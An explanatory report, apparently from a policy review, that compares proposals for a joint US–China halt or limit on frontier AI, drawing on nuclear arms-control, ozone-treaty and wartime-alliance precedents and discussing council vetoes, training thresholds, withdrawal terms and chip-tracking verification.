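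Unlike the Baruch Plan, joint leadership would have both governments write the terms, but the timing problem could easily return. The Soviet Union was behind and expected to catch up, so it had little reason to accept a freeze. China is in a similar position if Kokotajlo is right that its leaders think time is on their side. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the Baruch Plan because a government with a monopoly on the bomb officially adopted a policy of giving it up, although some officials supported the policy cynically.

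### A treaty that both superpowers wrote

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the nearest thing to a precedent for joint leadership. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. They put forward separate drafts there in 1965, and two years later President Johnson (1967) announced that they were submitting one together. As part of the bargain, according to a summary in the NonPro Archive (2023), the Americans accepted Soviet wording about an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed that the nuclear powers could veto amendments. The two delegations could not yet agree on the article on inspections, so they left it blank and submitted the rest.

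The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated because they both wanted to keep the bomb to a small group. Coe and Vaynman (2015) call the arrangement collusion, and trace it to the trouble that the first new nuclear states had caused inside each superpower's alliances. In their theory, the superpowers can stop the spread of nuclear weapons only if they work together to coerce the states that resist. Coercion is practical only if most states comply willingly, so the superpowers also have to offer them a bargain.

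Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that already had the bomb promised to work towards disarmament. The United States separately persuaded or coerced some states that found this insufficient into ending their nuclear programmes. Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among them.

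In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common conditions for sales. The group is the closest precedent for asking supplier states to control AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2008, however, it made an exception to its rules for India at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

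More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Dalton (2026) calls American efforts to stop their spread, often made with Soviet help, remarkably effective, and notes that the main exceptions, Israel, India and Pakistan, mostly had nuclear ambitions before the rules existed. Coe and Vaynman also find that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but earlier studies did not. Some of the states that stopped would probably have done so anyway.

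The NPT let its two leaders keep their weapons. The United States and China would have to stop their own frontier development, which would be much harder to win support for at home but easier to defend abroad. Other countries have long resented the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and the treaty's last three review conferences have failed. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. According to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Washington and Tehran clashed throughout the May 2026 conference, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the major powers' inaction and intransigence were cracking the treaty's foundations.

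### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted full inspections in 1992. It refused when inspectors asked to see sites they suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's board found North Korea in breach in 1993 and referred it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. North Korea had already announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision in June. It left in January 2003, and the IAEA referred it to the Security Council again. The United States reassured Russia that the referral did not mean immediate sanctions, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

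Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their refusal has made no practical difference. The Security Council imposed sanctions, with Russian and Chinese votes, only after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Iran International reports that Russia and China have since repaired relations with North Korea.

Iran stayed in the treaty while it enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, China, Russia and several European powers to limit enrichment in return for relief from UN sanctions. The agreement included a way around the veto problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. As UN News (2025) explains, any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, which then had to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If it failed, the old sanctions came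 back automatically, so neither Russia nor China could use a veto to protect Iran.

The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018. When Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions in 2025, the Security Council voted nine to four against continuing sanctions relief. The sanctions returned even though Russia and China had voted to continue the relief. The procedure worked as designed, but Russia called its use a violation of the deal. An automatic penalty can take effect despite a great power's opposition, but it can't make that power help enforce it.

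By then the dispute had turned into a war. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined the attacks, and both countries struck again in February 2026. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to key nuclear sites since the first attacks. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that a bomb needs, and what has happened to that uranium is uncertain. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto new sanctions in the Council, so these are unlikely.

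Iranian lawmakers have drafted a bill to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one who called membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack. Parliament was still debating an exit in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The United States replies that Iran broke the rules first. A state deciding whether to admit inspectors to its data centres would still want to know whether doing so made an attack less likely.

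Both cases support having the two strongest rivals lead together, since neither rival could enforce the rules alone, at least without bombing. They also suggest that enforcement suffers when the leaders quarrel over something else. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that great-power rivalry is weakening the tools that once kept other states from building nuclear weapons.

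### Limits the superpowers set on themselves

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the superpowers' own long-range weapons in 1972, and no third country had to join. Each government watched the other's missile sites by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. An AI training threshold that does not count post-training has much the same flaw. The two governments signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, and both said they would respect its limits, though the American Senate never ratified it. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but prepared the way for later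 treaties that did.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the American and Soviet arsenals and let inspectors check the cuts on site. Its last successor, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. According to Finke's survey of treaties, the two governments extended it by five years in early 2021, days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. At the NPT conference in May, negotiators removed the draft text's direct call for the two countries to start talks on a new treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

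A separate 1972 treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles. It had no end date, but either country could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists or rogue states. A bilateral AI agreement could fail in the same way if a third country began to catch up, which is one reason Finke wants it to include a withdrawal clause. China has never accepted such limits. When the Trump administration tried to bring it into nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, China refused because its arsenal was much smaller.

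Despite their hostility, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept some limit on their most important weapons for most of the 54 years from 1972 to 2026. An AI halt would not need to last as long, but it would have to work from the start. The superpowers took almost two decades to go from limiting launchers to making large cuts.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of an agreement that made staying out expensive. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used mostly in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States pushed for strict limits, and its main opponents were Western European governments whose chemical companies competed with American ones. The protocol followed a 1985 convention that committed governments to research but not to binding cuts.

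The protocol banned its members from buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and later from selling to them. These bans became more powerful with every country that joined. A country that stayed out when most of the market was inside would lose its customers and suppliers, so it would do better to join even if its government cared little about ozone. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to join and comply.

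Help for poorer countries also mattered, alongside the trade measures. These countries got an extra ten years to make the cuts, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined only after that. Today 198 parties have ratified the ozone agreements, and the protocol is still in force.

A ban on selling AI chips to countries that refuse to join would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, and could be stronger because so few companies make the chips. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, and there is no substitute for frontier AI. During a halt, AI companies could still make money from their existing models but couldn't sell newer ones.

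### Enemies who fought on the same side

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the NPT is a misleading comparison for a halt. Nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology from outsiders while the countries that have it carry on, whereas MIRI wants to stop everyone, including superpowers and large companies. MIRI instead compares its proposal to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals join forces to defeat an urgent threat. In the Second World War, Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. In China, the Nationalists and the Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

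The comparison helps explain why governments might accept a very high cost. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its GDP a year, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost. Coalitions also end when the threat does, and their members plan for what follows, as the Allies did for the postwar financial system at the Bretton Woods conference. MIRI also wants the halt to be temporary, with governments using the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

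MIRI admits that a critic could say the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and that a data centre full of brilliant AI systems would look much like a hostile country. The comparison's greater weakness is timing. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, agreed to work with the Communists only after two of his own generals kidnapped him in December 1936. An AI coalition would have to form before anything comparable happened, because MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence from ever becoming a threat that armies must fight.

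Although they shared an enemy with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb without officially telling it, though Soviet spies found out. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and then Roosevelt about a postwar arms race, but the secrecy continued. Less than a year after the war ended, the same governments were arguing over the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Wartime alliances are good evidence that deeply hostile governments can cooperate, but much weaker evidence about whether they would refrain from secretly pursuing a decisive advance.

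### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without destroying itself, but it might lose everything if it built a superintelligence it could not control. This danger should make an AI agreement easier to keep, but only if both governments believe in it. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, restraint becomes easier as the danger to the developer grows. Zaidi and Dafoe observe, however, that the accident risks of AI are harder to see and can sound fantastic. Everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but the two governments may have to believe in the danger of AI without having seen a disaster.

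Governments owned the early nuclear programmes and could order them to stop, but private companies build most frontier AI and have money and political influence they can use to oppose restrictions. Zaidi and Dafoe expected these companies to push the science forward whatever governments did. Private ownership makes a restriction harder to pass, though perhaps not harder to negotiate, since a government that limits companies is not giving up weapons it already has. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree to restrict a private industry, although that industry was much smaller.

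AI's commercial value makes it harder for the United States and China to agree, but would make it easier for them to recruit other countries once they had. In the 1940s nobody knew what nuclear energy would be worth, while AI already earns and attracts enormous sums, so a halt would cost much more. Scher and colleagues would reduce that cost by leaving current, safe uses of AI alone. If the two countries did agree, they would have more to offer countries that joined than the nuclear powers did, and more to withhold from those that refused.

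Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. That makes a secret advance more tempting and an AI agreement harder to keep.

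## How the two governments would share control

Two groups have worked out in detail how the United States and China could jointly restrict frontier AI. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement in which the two governments jointly control one set of rules for every member country and halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project would leave each government in charge of its own companies and let AI advance slowly, with superintelligence arriving in 2040. Both groups would move nearly all advanced chips into monitored data centres, and they differ mainly over who decides how those chips may be used and when the limits change.

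### A council of two

An Executive Council governs the coalition of countries that sign the draft agreement. The United States and China are the council's only initial members. The council sets policy and the budget, and appoints a director-general to run a technical body. That body tracks chips, reviews training runs, decides which research is too dangerous and proposes changes to the rules.

The council adopts changes only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the technical body. If the two governments disagree about a new rule, the old one stays. Neither government can dismiss the director-general alone, which gives the office some independence. Appointing one also requires both governments, and the draft has no procedure for a vacancy they cannot agree to fill.

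MIRI had earlier preferred a much wider council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same training limits but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats, and other countries elect the remaining ten. Most decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together. Scher and colleagues chose the narrower council because no agreement would work without both powers.

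Other members of the coalition can join the council's debates by invitation and see sensitive information, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and suggest that states with military or economic weight, or with leverage over AI, might bargain for a seat. They set no criteria for admission. Changing the governing structure requires an amendment, which needs consensus on the council, so the United States and China would both have to accept each new council member. Each new council member would also have a veto over decisions, as existing members do.

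### What the draft would stop

Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either inspector could refuse. A company in Brazil that wanted to train a model in this range would need approval from both governments.

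Anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach that level and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger groups of chips would have to be in declared facilities.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep using them. Any further training of those models would count as post-training, which would be banned separately above 10²³ FLOP. The draft defines training to include post-training, so it avoids the gap that a rule covering only pre-training would leave. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless either government objected.

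Scher and colleagues set the limit so low partly because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and partly because training keeps getting more efficient. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as DeepSeek's R1, which took four times the limit in January 2025, could be trained within the limit by about April 2026. After ten years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes nearly 60,000 times as much computing.

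The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research members must monitor and which they must prevent. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

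Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is unavoidable. In the United States, it would raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled, which is whether the government can make information secret even when private citizens produce it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for information about nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from revealing how the hydrogen bomb worked, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the question. An AI ban would affect many more people than the nuclear restrictions did. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences.

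### Changing the rules and leaving

The director-general can act without waiting for the council if delay would be a security risk. An emergency order can change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. It expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a tighter threshold would lapse if either government opposed it. The draft is unclear about whether that government could veto the order sooner.

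Larger changes require an amendment. Any member can suggest one, but the council can ignore the suggestion. An amendment takes effect for all members once the council agrees to it. All members meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They also want experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, governments to have strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to take over development.

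A member can leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, the same condition as in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or send them to places the council approves. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take action against it.

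These terms would strongly deter a small country, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce them on the United States, which has most of the world's AI supercomputing power. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as letting the United States and China install switches that shut down each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

### A staged start

Scher and colleagues also sketch stages, without dates, by which the two governments could reach a full agreement. Their leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The governments would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test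 ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect only after that, and later stages would prepare for superintelligence and eventually allow it.

This sequence resembles the superpowers' approach to nuclear arms control and requires little political will at the start. Scher and colleagues present it as one possible path without recommending it, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* advises against taking small steps first. Waiting could also make control technically harder. If developers trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

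### Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a story in which a wise American president makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, describes the main bargain, in which China accepts a monitored tie because it would otherwise expect to lose the race.

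The plan begins with something close to the MIRI proposal. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that countries would first declare their compute, then stop all new training, negotiate, and resume training under shared rules. According to the project's own *AI 2040 transparency plan*, large-scale AI research would stop for about six months in 2029.

From the early 2030s, existing companies train new models in monitored data centres. Both governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. If that work succeeds, governments give the AIs the final say over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows in 2040. If it fails, the pause can continue. The governments also use tradable compute permits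 to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others allow, with no global regulator to enforce the rules. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Allied war effort, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that governments sign and then carry out separately.

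Companies would have to publish how they train frontier models, but conversations with customers would stay private. The AI Futures Project calls this rule total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* treats it as the main way to decide the plan's regulations, because governments, companies and critics could all argue over the same evidence. However, no company could keep its algorithms secret, and a hidden project could use them too. The AI Futures Project also considered redacting the most sensitive parts or keeping algorithms secret, but either would leave the public less well informed about safety.

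Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why the pause cannot last indefinitely. First, agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Second, the project estimates that governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a programme using the remaining 1.5% would need a little over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Third, better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to find. MIRI's draft restricts research to delay the third problem, but a halt lasting decades would still face the first two.

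Plan A's authors do not expect it to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives their individual estimates as 3% to 15%, and says they see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. Combined with the 5% to 20% range, that figure implies a chance of about 3% to 10% that an agreement would be reached and last ten years without being badly weakened. Even if the plan went ahead, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

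### Making progress reversible

Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped, so the new race would go much faster. At the doubling rate in Gan's model, compute would grow 10-fold in about 20 months and 100-fold in about 40.

Plan A tries to solve this by ensuring that compute built after the deal would not survive if the deal collapsed. Each government could hold switches that destroy the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's territory. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

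If it worked, the response window would shrink much more slowly than in Gan's model. But after destroying chips, the two governments would return to their old stock with much better algorithms. Two years of algorithmic progress at the usual pace is worth a ninefold increase in compute, and total research transparency would have given those algorithms to everyone.

The threat could also be dangerous itself. Friedman argues that data centres built to be vulnerable might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, since it would lose its own data centres if it waited. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a rival was starting a dangerous AI programme. A government might also use the switch for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could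 gain by destroying both countries' new compute.

Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each country can retaliate after an attack. Plan A has that feature only if neither government can disable the other's switches before using its own.

### When to lift the limits

Finke reviewed eight sets of past agreements and found that none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. He then judged possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four standards: whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. He considers the first the most important, followed by governments' freedom.

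A fixed end date for the limits is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the level of danger, and companies could use the last months to prepare for a surge. Ending the limits after a period without AI accidents would tempt people who want to keep them to cause one. Under Scher and colleagues' idea of waiting for a global AI project, any country whose participation was required could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

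Progress in safety is the measure most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to define. Finke gives the example of a company that paid people to try to make its AI produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the company opening the challenge to the public.

Nobody can yet write a good condition for raising limits on AI, so Finke recommends that governments set the limits first and work out the condition later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose what must be true before the limits rise. Its proposals would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the proposals, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

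A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke's example is an outsider that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so members need to be able to resume development within that time. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they see withdrawal itself as the danger. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

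### What happens when they disagree

The three proposals differ on the main points as follows:

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The United States and China, by consensus | Each government for its own companies, bargaining over shared rules | All the signatories, using a new organisation's proposals |
| **What they limit** | Training runs and research | Capability, under a rising ceiling | Training runs |
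| **How limits change** | The director-general for 30 days, then the council | Both governments raise the ceiling together | Agreed conditions after five years |
| **How a country leaves** | 12 months' notice, giving up its AI chips | Collapse of the deal lets rivals destroy new compute | Four months' notice |
| **If they cannot agree** | The existing limits stay | They keep bargaining | The agreement ends |

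Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, either government can keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them, so the more cautious government decides whether they stay. Under Finke's terms, either government can end the limits by refusing an extension, which leaves the decision to the less cautious one. A government worried about a permanent halt would prefer Finke's terms, while one worried about a race after year five would prefer the draft agreement.

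During a deadlock on the council, models trained within the limits would still get more capable if some research continued in secret or in countries outside the coalition. The more cautious government could stop the limits from rising, but it could not lower them in response for more than a month without the other government's consent.

The veto also extends to enforcement. Inspecting a suspicious site at short notice requires consensus on the council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To address this, the draft lets each government use its own intelligence services and act alone. A country with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence can take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews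 the action afterwards, but if its usual consensus rule applied, a council member could veto any criticism of its own strike.

When the two leaders disagree about a serious breach, the draft agreement relies on one nuclear power tolerating an attack by another. Neither government seems likely to accept a strike on its own territory just because a treaty required it to. Explicit rules might still help, since each would know in advance what could provoke a strike.

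Plan A has even less procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn new skills after their release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, countries ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with settled rules, and that governments would hesitate to put their most valuable investments at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes. It adds that any tie-breaking rule acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa.

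Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would be better than the present situation even without a fixed procedure. His view is plausible for disagreements about a single technique, where each government can see the research and offer to match the other's ban. It is less convincing for disagreements about how high to set the ceiling, because a country that expected to gain more from the next step would always have a reason to argue for taking it.

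### Rule by two

Both designs resemble a condominium, in which two powers jointly govern others. Under the draft agreement, members without a council seat would have to accept amendments they could not vote on. In Plan A, most other countries would be what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for AI access and a share of the wealth. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would accept a system in which democracies could outvote it.

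The two governments might also use their joint control against their own citizens. If nearly all AI ran in monitored data centres, governments could read much of what people asked it. Plan A includes privacy rules, but the critic finds nothing in it that would make either government follow them. Another participant in the same discussion argues that any governments able to carry out such a plan would, from their own point of view, do better with a version that also gave them more power.

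Kokotajlo answered that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator, and that the public would at least see how companies trained their AIs. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison. They think that without an agreement, an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. These replies are reasonable if the alternative is an unrestrained race to superintelligence, but they are less reassuring to people who expect AI to progress more slowly. They would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent something they do not think is about to happen.

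### Whether each state could do its part

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths. The American president suddenly directs companies and infrastructure as the Chinese government can, while China becomes as open to independent auditors as an American institution. He argues that being frightened enough does not make a government capable of every task. China is good at financing construction and directing industry, but poorly suited to disclosing military work or accepting outside limits on the Communist Party. In the United States, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

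The American half of this charge is weaker than the Chinese half. Scher and colleagues list several times the United States has regulated private industry to meet international commitments, including through laws that followed the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The federal government also stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. These industries were smaller and less politically powerful than AI, but the legal methods exist. Regulating at home first, as Kokotajlo now recommends, would also give the United States time to develop the necessary skills before negotiating.

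China would have to change more. Plan A would require Chinese companies to publish their frontier research, while the draft agreement would require them to stop it and let foreign inspectors examine any mid-sized training runs. The draft agreement is stricter, but a government that values secrecy might find it easier to accept, because ending the research would leave fewer secrets to protect.

Friedman also thinks Plan A skips the hardest negotiation. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but Washington would be reluctant to grant either. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved America's lead as containment. He would start with a hotline, advance notice of large projects, limited visits to civilian data centres, and common tests for a few dangerous abilities. These are close to the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, so the disagreement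 is largely about whether there is time to go slowly. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

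## How Washington and Beijing could check each other

A government will hold back its own companies only if it can tell that its rival is doing the same. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries could manage without trust if they agreed on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. They would still need verification, a way for each to get evidence that the other is keeping the agreement. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments were exploring an alert system for AI incidents. That system would pass on warnings but would not prove compliance.

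Most proposals concentrate on chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found plenty of methods for controlling chips that inspectors already know about but fewer for detecting hidden ones, where they expect enforcement to fail first.

### Declaring the data centres

Each government would start by giving the other a list of its data centres and the AI chips in them. Some nuclear treaties began the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reported the number, type and location of the weapons that a treaty limited, and their satellites and inspectors could then check those reports.

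A declaration is weak evidence by itself. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's science advisers, warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. A declaration is useful mainly because it makes any undeclared site a breach, so an inspector who finds one doesn't have to prove what the chips there were doing.

Satellite images can test a declaration cheaply. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared public statements about two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with images of the sites. It found mismatches between the companies' announcements and activity on the ground. Commercial announcements tend to be optimistic, but a treaty declaration could also be wrong for more mundane reasons.

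Neither government knows enough about its own industry. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China has more regulation, but it splits the work among several ministries and agencies. Both governments could fairly quickly order companies to report their chips, though the United States would probably need a new law to do it thoroughly.

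### Finding the chips that already exist

The next step is to find whatever the declarations left out. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and domestic police forces would do this together, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft would also require anyone holding more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a monitored facility.

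Public information already shows who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites.

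Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly by demanding records that researchers cannot see. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips sit in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. The records would be poorest for smuggled chips, which matter most in China. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include these chips, so Washington might need to offer some kind of amnesty.

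Satellites cannot reliably detect data centres near the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they can dependably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the limit. Below that size, cooling equipment is a less clear sign of a data centre.

The draft's own figure, that 16 H100s take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, shows what chips in that gap could do:

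| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | What the number represents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ban | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The most allowed outside monitored sites | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | The smallest site satellites reliably find | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 40,000 | About 1.5% of China's chips | 7 hours | 5 months |

The last row applies Plan A's missing 1.5% to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in China. All three rows assume that the owner could power the chips and run them as one system, so they are best cases for a cheater. Even so, a government that found 98.5% of its rival's chips could only limit the size of a banned training run, not rule one out.

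The AI Futures Project's more reassuring estimate is that a hidden programme would take over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This assumes that the programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and that legal AI models keep improving. *Additional research for Plan A* describes this modelling as a current best guess. The same hidden chips would be more dangerous under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because legal models would stop improving and a cheat would have only a fixed level of capability to surpass.

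Ordinary computers are a smaller problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over many places reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

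### Following new chips from the factory

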